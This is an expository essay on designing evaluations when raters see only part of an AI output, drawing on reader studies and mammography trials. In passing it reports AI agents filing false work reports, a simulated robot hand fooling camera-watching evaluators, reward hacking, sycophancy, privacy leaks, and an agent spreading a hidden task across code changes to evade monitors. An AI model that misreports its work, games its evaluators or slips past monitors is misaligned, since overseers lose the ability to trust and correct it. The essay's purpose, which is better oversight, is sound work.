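# Designing evaluations when raters see only part of the output

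## Raters, views and the parts of an output they leave out

Developers of AI systems often need to evaluate something too large for anyone to inspect whole, such as a long program, the summary of a book, or the record of an AI agent that has taken several hundred steps. The person or model judging it works from an excerpt, a summary, a screenshot or a test result. How far to trust the judgment depends partly on the judge's skill and partly on what the judge didn't see. Radiologists have long had a similar problem, because an X-ray image shows the body from only one side. Medical statisticians have developed ways to test how well people judge from such images, but it is less clear how much of that work applies to AI.

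OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case of the problem. It presents a method, developed with DeepMind, for training an agent on people's judgements of its behaviour. In one task, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to evaluators watching through that one camera. The developers then added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth, which solved this particular problem. Without the lines, more careful evaluators would probably not have helped much, because a real grasp differed from a fake one in distance from the camera, and the flat picture showed very little about distance.

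*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train an agent indirectly from human judgements. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate model learns to score the agent's behaviour so that preferred clips get higher totals. If two clips have totals R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). The agent trains to raise its predicted score, produces new clips, and the cycle repeats. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions and the model scored the rest, so behaviour that merely looked right in a clip could earn reward.

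The example has the parts found in every evaluation of this sort. The *output* is the whole thing being judged, here the hand's movement in three dimensions. A *view* is any part or rendering of the output that someone sees. The *rater* is the person or AI model that gives the verdict; radiologists call a human rater a reader. A *case* is one item to be judged, such as one patient or one agent run. A *fault* is something the rater should find, such as a failed grasp, a bug, a breach of instructions or a tumour.

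Verdicts are used to measure AI systems as well as to train them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes written by AI agents. The changes had already passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. After correcting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimated that they would have rejected about half of the changes (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so the figure is a poor guide to what current agents can do. It does show how much automated test results can differ from experienced reviewers' verdicts on the same code.

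An agent's output is usually a *trajectory*, or run, which is the full record of its steps on one task, including its reasoning, its actions and the results it received. In *OSReward* (2026), a collection of runs by agents that operate a computer screen, each step pairs a screenshot with the agent's thought and action. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) separates the trajectory from the outcome, the state in which the agent leaves its surroundings. Even a complete trajectory can leave out something that matters. For example, an agent can end by writing that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

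### Four kinds of partial view

An *excerpt* is a piece of the output shown in its original form, without the rest. The two-second clips were excerpts. Ordinary code review also uses them. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reviewer normally gets the changed lines and the agent's own description, but not the trajectory that records what the agent read, ran and abandoned.

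Showing a rater the missing part of an output can change its verdict. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked an AI assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the question. An AI judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, understandably, since declining to guess is usually good behaviour. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

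A *rendering* covers the whole output but omits a dimension of it. A single camera angle and a plain X-ray both omit depth. A test result omits much more, since it shows only whether a program passes or fails on the inputs tested. Some of the code changes that METR's maintainers rejected had passed the tests but failed to fix the problem or broke something elsewhere in the project. Others worked but fell short of the project's standards for readable code, which a test of behaviour would not measure.

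A *summary* is an account of the output written by someone other than the rater, and coding agents often write their own. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' closing reports with the logs of their actions in 5,851 real programming sessions. A report referred to about one action in eleven, and an AI model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. These numbers make the reports look worse than they are, because the researchers matched each statement to at most one action, so a sentence covering ten similar edits counted as covering one. Readers also don't need a report to list every file the agent opened.

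A summary can mislead by omission, as an excerpt or a camera angle can, but it can also report things that never happened, which is more serious. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports against the records behind them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. In one session, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Only after that did the agent discover that its new routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. A rater who had only the report would have had no reason to doubt that the change worked.

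In the remaining kind, *full access with too little time*, the rater is given the whole output but cannot read it all. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a data set for checking AI judges, needed about 20 minutes per trajectory on one benchmark and 30 on another that involved more code. For *OSReward*, three people independently read every screenshot, thought and action of each run, which took roughly 800 hours including the later reviews.

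Few developers read everything a coding agent produces. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents. One insisted on reading every line of code for serious work, but many relied on the agent's plan, test results or a quick look at the change summary. A rater in this position has the full record but forms a partial view of it, often from a mix of summaries, renderings and excerpts. A suspicious rater can still go back to the unread material, which the people watching the robot hand could not do.

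### Reader studies and the measures they use

Radiologists test judgement from partial views in reader studies. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a study in which readers interpret medical images for a specified task and give an objective answer, such as a rating of how likely it is that a disease is present. Asking clinicians whether they like a new tool does not count as such a study. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several readers judge several cases, and the analysis accounts for variation among both so that the result can hold for readers and patients outside the study. Investigators typically compare readers' interpretations with and without an AI aid. A reference standard, such as a biopsy, determines the correct answer.

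An evaluation of agent runs can use the same design, with trajectories in place of patients, although it is not obvious what would replace the biopsy. The measures apply unchanged. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 agent runs, 20 of which contain a fault.

| | Faulty runs flagged (of 20) | Sound runs flagged (of 80) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
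| Rater A | 12 | 8 | 60% | 10% | 75% |
| Rater B | 19 | 36 | 95% | 45% | 75% |

The *detection rate*, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of faulty cases that the rater flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases that the rater flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound cases that the rater passes. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the detection rate and specificity. A rater who passes everything scores 50%, as does one who tosses a coin, on average. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute here because a rater who passed all 100 runs without looking would be right 80 times.

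Raters A and B have the same balanced accuracy but would be useful for quite different jobs. A misses eight faulty runs in 20, while B misses only one but sends back nearly half of the sound work. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that look for defects in drone pictures of power lines, shows a similar split in practice, with some models making mostly misses and others mostly false alarms. It therefore makes sense to report the miss and false-alarm rates alongside balanced accuracy.

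Human experts also raise false alarms fairly often. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68%. If every accepted change counts as sound, their false-alarm rate was about 32%. Some of these rejections may reflect taste, and some may have occurred because the maintainers had to work without their usual automated checks during the study.

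The last measure, the *AUC*, needs a graded score from the rater instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that the rater scores a randomly chosen faulty case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. The 100 runs above contain 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one faulty and one sound case, and a rater who scored at random would order about half of them correctly. The AUC depends only on this ordering, so it does not change with where the rater draws the line between flagging and passing. A and B might have the same AUC and differ only in how readily they flag a case.

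In principle, prevalence, the share of cases that are faulty, does not affect any of these measures. Petrick and colleagues make this point about sensitivity, specificity and the AUC. This is one reason investigators can include a higher share of diseased patients in a study than a clinic would see.

### A run of 400 steps

An agent run of 400 steps might be divided into 40 *windows*, unbroken excerpts of ten steps each. The rater has time to read four of them.

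A run of this length is fairly long but realistic. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In each run, human annotators marked the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. The median run continued for 48 steps after that step, and 28.4% continued for more than 100. A rater who used all four windows on the end of a run would see only its last 40 steps, and would miss the decisive step in at least half of these runs.

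Choosing windows at random is not much better. If a fault sits in a single window and leaves no trace in the others, a rater who opens four of the 40 windows will detect it only 10% of the time, even if they never overlook a fault in a window they open. If they also never raise a false alarm, their balanced accuracy is 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Real faults are often easier to detect, because they spread over several windows or leave visible damage elsewhere.

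### How a fault escapes

In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, for example, an agent planning a trip recorded the nightly price of its lodgings as the price of a two-night stay. A later check corrected a separate mistake in the budget for food and activities but left the lodging total unchanged. If a 400-step run contained this mistake, the rater could miss it in three ways.

The mistake may be in a part of the output that the rater doesn't see. The rater reads four other windows, where the plan looks orderly and the sums add up. If nothing in those windows reveals the mistake, a more skilled rater would miss it too. Mathematical proofs can make this limit exact.

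A rater can also miss a fault that is in view. For example, an open window may show the wrong price among a dozen other figures, and the rater overlooks it. This is the most common kind of error in radiology. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports that 60–80% of errors are failures to spot an abnormality that was visible in retrospect.

In the remaining 20–40% the reader notices the fault but misjudges it. Our rater might look at the price, find it low, and decide that the hotel was offering a discount. Eye-tracking researchers separate the two kinds of error by how long the reader looked at the spot. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (2021) notes that a single cut-off can misclassify an error, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Judging remains difficult even with more material. Zhang's annotators had the complete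 history of each run, but pairs who examined the same run named the same decisive step only 40.3% of the time.

Brady's percentages leave out faults that the image never showed, because those do not count as reading errors. A Norwegian study by Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, gives some idea of how common they are. Three radiologists reviewed the screening images for 46 breast cancers diagnosed after a negative screening, knowing where each cancer had turned up. They found obvious signs in eight cases (17%) and faint or non-specific signs in 19. In the other 19 (41%), they found nothing at the site that would have justified calling the woman back.

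The sample is small, and knowing a cancer's location makes its signs easier to see. It is also unclear how many of those last 19 cancers were visible at the screening, since 17 were found more than a year later. A finished agent run does not change after the rater reviews it. An evaluator who logs which windows the rater opened can later check whether the faulty step was on the rater's screen.

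## What a view cannot reveal to any rater

Sound and faulty outputs sometimes look exactly alike in a view, so the rater can only guess. More often they look slightly different, and a good rater can do somewhat better than guessing. A short proof gives the highest balanced accuracy that any rater, whether a person, an AI model or a committee, can reach from a given view. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) uses this limit to measure how well AI models check an AI assistant's replies.

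### The limit and its proof

Take any set of views, such as all those in which a program's tests pass. Some share of sound outputs will produce a view in that set, and so will some share of faulty outputs. The *total variation distance*, or TV, is the largest gap between these two shares that any set can give. A TV of 0 means that sound and faulty outputs produce every view equally often. A TV of 1 means that no view can come from both. The limit is

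balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV.

To prove it, let A be the set of views that the rater passes. Let P₀(A) be the share of sound outputs whose view falls in A, and P₁(A) the share of faulty ones. The rater passes a share P₀(A) of the sound outputs and flags a share 1 − P₁(A) of the faulty ones. The average of the two is ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)], and by definition the difference in brackets is at most TV. A rater reaches the limit by passing every view that is more common among sound outputs than faulty ones and flagging the rest. Randomizing does not help, because a randomized rule is a mixture of fixed rules and cannot do better on average than the best of them.

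Suppose that 90% of an agent's sound runs and 60% of its faulty runs pass their automated tests. If the rater sees only the test result, TV is 0.3 and the limit is 65%. The rater can reach this limit by flagging every run that fails its tests, which catches 40% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

A second signal could come from a tool that scans code for common mistakes. It finds nothing in 80% of sound runs and 50% of faulty ones, and within each group its result is independent of the test results. By itself, the scanner would also give a limit of 65%. Together, the tests and the scanner produce four possible views.

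| Tests | Scanner | Sound runs | Faulty runs | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Clean | 72% | 30% | Pass |
| Pass | Warning | 18% | 30% | Flag |
| Fail | Clean | 8% | 20% | Flag |
| Fail | Warning | 2% | 20% | Flag |

The best rater now passes a run only when both results are good. TV is 0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42, so the limit rises to 71%. The detection rate rises from 40% to 70%, but the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 28%. If the scanner only repeated the test result, it would add no information.

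A view with a low limit can still be useful. Of the 100 runs in the previous section, 20 were faulty, and the tests would fail in about eight faulty runs and eight sound ones. Someone who read the failing runs in full would find a fault in about half of them, compared with a fifth of all runs.

In a real evaluation, nobody knows exactly how often each view occurs, so nobody can calculate TV directly. But a good score gives a lower bound on it. If a rater gets 80% of a large set of fresh cases right, TV must be about 0.6 or more. A poor score is harder to interpret, because another rater might notice something this one missed.

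Radiology researchers have a similar idea, the *ideal observer*, a hypothetical reader who makes the best possible use of the data. In *Application of learned ideal observers for estimating task-based performance bounds*, Li, Villa and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to approximate ideal observers for simulated breast scans. This type of scanner measures X-rays from many directions, and software turns the measurements into a picture. However good the software is, the picture cannot contain more evidence about a tumour than the raw measurements.

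The researchers compared a conventional reconstruction method with a neural network that cleaned up its pictures. On a standard scale of similarity to the true breast, where 1 is a perfect match, the cleaned pictures scored above 0.99 and the conventional ones between 0.69 and 0.79. Yet in almost every comparison, the approximate ideal observer detected tumours slightly less well in the cleaned pictures. With 32 directions and the easiest task, its AUC was 0.845 for the cleaned pictures and 0.870 for the conventional ones.

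The same lesson applies to summaries of agent runs. A summary written from the record alone cannot contain more evidence than the record. But a rater with only ten minutes may judge better from a clear summary than from a log too long to read in that time.

The limit also depends on the set of cases. Li and colleagues compared a scan from 256 directions with one from 32 directions at eight times the beam intensity. The ideal observer did equally well with both scans when every simulated patient had the same breast tissue, but did better with 256 directions when the tissue varied.

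### Faults that only two windows together show

The tests and the scanner each gave some evidence on their own. In a harder case, neither of two windows gives any evidence by itself. Suppose an agent reads a customer's file in window 5, and the file lists a parcel's weight in either pounds or kilograms. In window 30, the agent orders the shipping and enters the weight in one of those units. The units match in sound runs and differ in faulty ones. In both kinds of run, each window shows pounds half the time and kilograms half the time.

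A rater who opens only window 5 finds pounds in half of the sound runs and half of the faulty runs, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0 and the rater's accuracy is limited to 50%. The same is true of window 30. A rater who opens both can be right every time, because the pair has a TV of 1.

An evaluator who tested the windows one at a time would therefore conclude that neither was worth showing. It makes more sense to ask what a window adds to those the rater has already read. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proves a result like this for monitors that read an AI model's written reasoning. Reading the reasoning raises the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information the reasoning carries about the property in question, beyond what the monitor already has. If I is zero, reading it cannot help.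 The formula is less informative when I is large. For a rater who has read window 5, window 30 has I = ln 2, or about 0.69, so the formula allows a gain of 118 percentage points when the true gain is 50.

### What the rater does not know or fails to use

A rater who scores below the limit has not used all of the evidence. Xu divides the gap between a rater's score and 100% into what the view lacks, what the rater does not know and what the rater fails to use.

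In the example with the tests and the scanner, the limit is 71%. Suppose a rater cannot interpret the scanner's warnings. The best they can score using the tests alone is 65%, and they score 60%. Of the 40-point shortfall, 29 points come from information missing from the view, 6 from not understanding the scanner, and 5 from applying the test results inconsistently. Only a better view could recover the 29 points. An explanation of the warnings might recover the 6, and a fixed procedure might recover the 5.

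*Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* describes a related practice in vision research and medical imaging, where researchers compare people with the ideal observer to account for how much relevant information the image contains. The line between knowledge and use is less clear because it depends on which rules the evaluator thinks the rater could have followed, and two evaluators might reasonably disagree about that.

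In Xu's experiments, an AI assistant serves several customers and sometimes tells one customer another's personal details. A rater model reads the request and the reply, then decides whether the reply is safe to release. Xu prepared 40 kinds of detail, each with four interchangeable values. For each case, a program randomly assigned one value to the customer and a different one to someone else. A correct reply states the customer's own value, and a leak states the other person's. Because the assignment was random, a leaked value looks no more suspicious than a correct one, and TV is exactly 0.

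To add a visible signal, Xu made some leaks state a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. The share of leaks with this flaw equals TV. At a TV of 0, the nine models tested scored about 50% on average, as the proof requires. At a TV of 1, they averaged only 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that checked each value against a list scored 100%.

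Xu then added an instruction to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the requested field. Among the seven models that took both versions, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. When TV was 0, the same instruction made no real difference (50.3% without it, 49.2% with it).

In another version, TV was again 1, but a particular value from the correct list signaled a leak. Only someone who knew which value Xu's program had picked could use this signal, and the models averaged 49.8%. Xu counts that shortfall as missing knowledge. The models presumably know that a blood type isn't an address, so Xu counts the shortfall in the earlier version as a failure to use the evidence.

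Xu concludes that the failure to use evidence is mostly not caused by a lack of capability. This is harder to establish, since a more capable model might think of the check without a hint. Xu found no relationship between capability and score, but a test of nine models could have detected only a strong one. The models also had to give a bare verdict in at most 40 tokens (word pieces), which left little room to reason first. The models Xu names, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2024 and 2025. Current models may do much better than 60.9%, though no model can beat 50% on average when TV is 0.

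In an earlier version of the test, Xu wrote the pairs of values by hand, and two AI judges certified that none of the 40 gave the leak away. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order, the other customer's value was the larger, higher or later one, so a rater could beat chance by flagging large values. Three of Xu's findings no longer held once the values were assigned at random. Anyone who needs test cases without a signal should probably also assign the values at random rather than rely on a judge to spot the clues.

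### Properties that need a second run

Some faults concern what an agent would have done in other circumstances. For example, an assistant is *sycophantic* if its answers follow the user's opinion. When a user believes a true claim, an honest assistant agrees because the claim is true, while a sycophantic one would have agreed even if it were false. Their replies can be identical, but an evaluator can tell them apart by asking again with the user taking the opposite view.

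Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced the term *hyperproperty* for such cases. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable runs, so an inspector can check each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set of trace properties, and checking one can require comparing runs with each other. Secure information flow is one of their examples. Xu's privacy leak also fits, because the reply is a leak by virtue of depending on another customer's data. Radiology offers little help with this problem, because whether a patient has a tumour does not depend on how the same patient would have looked under different conditions.

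Xu tested whether a rater could simply imagine the second run. In the executed version, Xu changed the other customer's data and ran the same request through the system again. Some models also received a rule to flag the reply if the stated value differed between the runs. The table gives average balanced accuracy.

| What the rater had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
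| Two executed runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining a second run could not have helped, because the rater builds it from the view it already has. The imagined run adds no new evidence about this case, however long the rater thinks. The models' guesses matched the real second run 1.2% of the time, while picking one of the four values at random would have matched 25% of the time. Usually the model repeated the value it could see, found no difference and passed the reply.

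When Xu offered "cannot verify" as an answer, the models chose it in only 12.6% of the cases where it was correct. Llama 3.1 8B passed 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 81% of the sound replies.

For sycophancy, the models averaged 49.6% from one run and 50.2% with an imagined second run. Two executed runs raised the average to 80.6%, and the comparison rule raised it to 83.9%. Individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o fell from 99% to 89% when it received the rule. So a procedure that works for privacy leaks needs to be tested again before anyone uses it for something else.

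Most of these cases were short and artificial. In longer synthetic sessions with 16 turns of tool calls and results, the models scored 86.3% with two executed runs and the rule. As the sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of the seven models lost up to 39 points, while the others held steady or improved. Xu also exploited a real flaw in the software of a production AI server. The models scored a little over 90% on the resulting records with both runs and the rule.

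A second run is harder to arrange for a 400-step agent than for a short reply. The agent may take a different path each time for reasons unrelated to the fault. Xu shows that detecting a difference of size ε between two conditions can take on the order of 1/ε² runs in each, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many. Some actions, such as sending an email, are hard to repeat safely. An agent that recognises the second run as a test might also behave better in it.

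### Narrow and broad comparisons

Since two runs usually differ in harmless ways, the rater must decide which differences count. Xu compared a narrow rule that checks only the value the customer requested with a broad rule that flags any difference. In these cases the leak could also appear in a second channel, a detail the assistant mentioned in passing.

| | Leaks in the requested value caught | Off-channel leaks caught | Sound replies flagged |
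|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad rule | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

A formula explains the trade-off. Let P be the probability that a leak appears in one of the channels the rater watches. Let β be the probability that none of those channels changes for innocent reasons. A rater who flags any difference in a watched channel has a false-alarm rate of 1 − β. A leak escapes only if it falls outside the watched channels and none of them happens to change, so the detection rate is 1 − (1 − P)β. The balanced accuracy is then

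½(1 + Pβ).

Watching more channels raises P but lowers β. Suppose a reply has ten channels, a leak is equally likely to appear in any of them, and each channel has a 20% chance of changing for reasons unrelated to a leak.

| Channels watched | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 20% | 54% |
| 5 | 84% | 67% | 58% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% | 55% |

Even the best choice does little better than chance. With 20 channels instead of ten, the best possible accuracy is about 54%. Reducing innocent changes helps much more. If each of the ten channels has only a 2% chance of an innocent change, the rater can watch all of them and reach 91% accuracy. A practical way to do this is to compare the meaning of two replies rather than their wording.

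Xu describes the trade-off as structural, but the formula covers only raters who treat every difference alike. It also assumes that channels change independently, which is unlikely when an assistant rewrites a whole reply. GPT-4o did not apply the broad rule literally. It flagged only 6% of sound replies and caught 40% of the off-channel leaks. Its balanced accuracy on those leaks was 67%, compared with 57% for the average model under the broad rule. It still missed most of the leaks, but its result suggests that the formula does not apply to a rater who can recognise harmless differences.

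### Having no proof is different from having no signal

No single reply can prove that an assistant is sycophantic, because an honest assistant could have written the same words. The reply can still contain evidence. Sycophantic assistants might flatter users more often or give weaker reasons for agreeing, and a rater could use these clues to do better than chance. Xu therefore distinguishes the lack of proof, which follows from the definition of sycophancy, from a TV of 0, which depends on how often real systems produce each reply. Xu's cases have a TV of 0 by design.

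Computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs a slice of the body from X-ray measurements in many directions, has a similar gap between proof and practice. In a slice made of four squares, two dense squares might sit at opposite corners, with light squares at the other two. Every horizontal or vertical beam crosses one dense square and one light one, whichever pair of corners is dense, so distinguishing the two arrangements requires a beam in another direction, such as a diagonal.

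Measuring from more directions does not remove the problem entirely. Shepp and Kruskal (1978), in *Computerized Tomography*, show a pattern that cancels out in four directions, so adding it to a slice would leave the measurements from those directions unchanged. Similar patterns exist for any finite number of directions, so CT has to work without proof that only one slice could fit the measurements.

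It works because only fine patterns can go undetected. Shepp and Kruskal describe a theorem by B. F. Logan that, roughly, n directions are enough to recover detail up to a fineness that grows with n. In theory the directions could even lie close together, but Shepp and Kruskal thought this would probably require unrealistically precise measurements.

This reassurance applies only partly to AI. A tumour of any size affects many neighbouring points in a scan, so a moderate number of views can reveal it. But a fault in a program may be a single wrong character, and the code around it may look normal. We therefore can't use the number of directions a CT scan needs to estimate how many windows an agent run needs.

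### Faults that appear across many runs

A rater can see some faults only by comparing many runs. Xu describes work by Stein and colleagues (2026), who argue that judges reading one run at a time must miss some of these faults. They combined evidence from sets of 10 to 600 runs to look for distributed abuse, in which someone spreads harmful activity over many runs, and for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the way a task awards points. They base their argument on the theory of hyperproperties. Under that theory, a single run cannot prove that such a fault exists, but a judge might still find useful clues in one.

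Weak clues can add up quickly. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) applies this to telling machine-written text from human writing. If the two sources differ at all, the TV between sets of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent is a reliable version that passes its tests in 90% of runs or an unreliable one that passes in 60%. Seeing one run limits accuracy to 65%. Ten independent runs raise the limit to 88%, and twenty raise it to 95%. More runs help identify the version, but they don't show which runs contain a fault.

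But more material does not always help a real rater. Xu also describes a study by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that received more of the raw history remained easy to evade. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes cut the evasion rate for gradual attacks from 93% to 47%.

An OpenAI guide to evaluating multi-agent systems gives a more ordinary reason to compare runs, which is that one agent may repeatedly miss the same signal. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes an AI system that tests such suspicions. It calculates statistics over all the runs, compares details in 50 to 100 of them, and repeats the closer comparisons with different samples. Its instructions forbid general conclusions from comparisons of fewer than 20 runs and allow high confidence only with more than 100. These thresholds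 are reasonable for common faults but too low for rare ones. If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of missing it.

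## What a second view adds: the evidence from mammography

A mammogram is an X-ray picture of a breast pressed flat between two plates. Radiographers usually take two, from different directions. In the *oblique* view, the beam crosses the breast at a slant, from the inner side towards the outer. In the *head-to-foot* (craniocaudal) view, it passes straight down.

In either picture, everything along the beam's path appears at the same spot. Dense tissue and tumours both look white, so healthy tissue can hide a tumour. Two patches of healthy tissue at different depths can also overlap and look like a tumour. From another direction, the tumour may no longer overlap the tissue that hid it, and the two patches usually appear separately.

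Britain's screening programme started in 1988 with a single view, because the Swedish research behind it had used one. It was still unclear in the early 1990s how one-view and two-view mammography compared, according to *Improved sensitivity of breast cancer screening with two-view mammography*, Queen Mary, University of London's account of research it led.

### The trial of 1995

*UKCCCR multicentre randomised controlled trial of one and two view mammography* (Wald, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) compared one-view and two-view screening in 40,163 women aged 50 to 64 attending their first screening at nine English centres. The trial randomly assigned each woman to have one view, two views, or two views with one reader seeing only one of them and another seeing both.

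| | One view | Two views |
|---|---|---|
| Women found to have cancer, per 1,000 | 5.52 | 6.84 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 8.16% | 6.97% |
| Cost per examination | £22.00 | £26.46 |
| Cost per cancer found | £5,310 | £5,330 |

Screening with two views found 24% more women with cancer than screening with one (95% confidence interval 16% to 31%) and led to 15% fewer recalls (6% to 23%). Per 10,000 women, that is about 13 more cancers found and 132 fewer healthy women recalled. About one in ten recalled women had cancer with two views, compared with one in 15 with one view. Each extra cancer cost about £5,400 to find, close to the average cost of finding the others.

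The split arm is also a useful design for AI evaluations. Both readers judge the same woman, so differences between women cannot explain why their verdicts differ. The cause could still be a difference between the readers, unless they take turns reading the single view.

Queen Mary, University of London adds that readers did not know whether a second view existed. Readers who expect a second view might put off judging a doubtful shadow until they see it, which would make the single view look worse than it is for someone who has nothing else. An evaluator can easily keep an AI judge from knowing about other views by giving each view to a fresh copy of the model and not mentioning the others.

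In 1995 the health department told screening units to take two views at a woman's first screening, and it later extended this to every visit. In Wales between 2000 and 2005, screening found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 women with one view and 7.8 with two. This comparison was not randomised, but another audit found that cancers diagnosed between screenings were about a third less common among women first screened with two views, which suggests that many of the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within a few years.

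### Why both kinds of error can fall

A reader with one view can find more cancers by recalling women on weaker signs, but will also recall more healthy women. A stricter reader recalls fewer healthy women but misses more cancers. In the trial, detection rose while recalls fell, so a change in the recall threshold cannot explain the result.

Suppose a rater marks each view of an agent's run as clear, doubtful or suspicious. The rater marks a view of a sound run clear 80% of the time, doubtful 15% and suspicious 5%. For a faulty run, the figures are 20%, 30% and 50%. Among sound runs, and likewise among faulty runs, the marks on two views are independent.

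| Views | When the rater flags the run | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Suspicious | 50% | 5% |
| One | Suspicious or doubtful | 80% | 20% |
| Two | One suspicious, the other suspicious or doubtful | 55% | 2% |
| Two | At least one suspicious, or both doubtful | 84% | 12% |

For each one-view rule, some two-view rule catches more faults and raises fewer false alarms. A rater with a single view has to treat all doubtful runs alike, but with a second view the rater can tell some of the faulty ones from the sound ones.

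As with the tests and the scanner, a second view that only repeated the first would add nothing. The gain also depends on how the rater combines the marks for the two views. Flagging every run with at least one view marked doubtful or suspicious would catch 96% of the faulty runs but also flag 36% of the sound ones.

Radiologists can do better than add up marks, because they look at both pictures together. They can check whether a shadow in one view has a counterpart at a matching place in the other. If it doesn't, the shadow is more likely to be overlapping tissue.

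### Which cancers the single view missed

Most of the extra cancers were visible in the oblique view. Queen Mary, University of London describes a follow-up study by Hackshaw and colleagues (2000) in which three radiologists independently examined the mammograms of 110 women with cancers detected by screening. Readers with one view had missed 23 of these cancers, but 21 of the 23 were visible on the oblique view.

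The missed cancers tended to be about 4 millimetres smaller than the others and had neither a spiky nor a round outline. They also tended to lie near the centre of the breast and to lack specks of calcium, although those two differences could easily be due to chance.

A more careful reader might not have caught the other 21 from the oblique view. Readers may have overlooked some of them and mistaken others for healthy tissue. The published figures don't separate these two errors, but an evaluator of agent runs would want to, because a second rater with the same view might catch what the first overlooked, while an ambiguous view calls for a different view.

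Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Why we still miss breast cancers* that between 9% and 38% of breast cancers appear in only one view. This is a much higher rate than two invisible cancers in 110, but the figures measure different things. The range covers cancers missing from either view, and a sign that readers overlook in ordinary practice may still be visible when someone looks again.

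Readers often dismiss a finding that appears in only one view, because many such findings are harmless. Chotai and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman with a slight distortion that was visible only in the head-to-foot view. One reader did not report it, but the other asked for further tests, and a biopsy found cancer. Its absence from the oblique view was some evidence against cancer, but not enough to justify skipping further tests. Chotai and colleagues recommend further imaging in such cases, such as ultrasound or an X-ray taken with only the suspicious area compressed.

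### When one view is nearly enough

*Tomosynthesis* reduces much of the tissue overlap within a single view. The X-ray tube moves through an arc while taking a series of low-dose exposures, and software turns them into a stack of thin slices. A reader can then see a tumour in one slice without most of the tissue above and below it. If a second view is valuable mainly because it separates overlapping tissue, it should add less to tomosynthesis than to an ordinary mammogram.

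In *One-view digital breast tomosynthesis as a stand-alone modality for breast cancer detection* (2017), Rodriguez-Ruiz, Gubern-Merida and colleagues asked six radiologists to read images of 181 women, 76 of whom had cancer. The average AUC was 0.808 with one tomosynthesis view, 0.812 with two ordinary mammogram views and 0.830 with two views of each type. None of these differences was statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a small benefit.

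The readers' experience seemed to matter. Three readers had worked with single tomosynthesis views in a large screening trial, and they detected about three-quarters of the cancers whether they had one view or all four images. The other three detected 69% with one tomosynthesis view and 79% with two ordinary mammograms. Each group had only three readers, and the groups were in different countries, so training is only one possible reason for the gap.

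The readers also saw each woman's single view first and more images of her immediately afterwards, so they must soon have learned to expect the extra images. Without the concealment used in the 1995 trial, some readers may have judged the single view less carefully.

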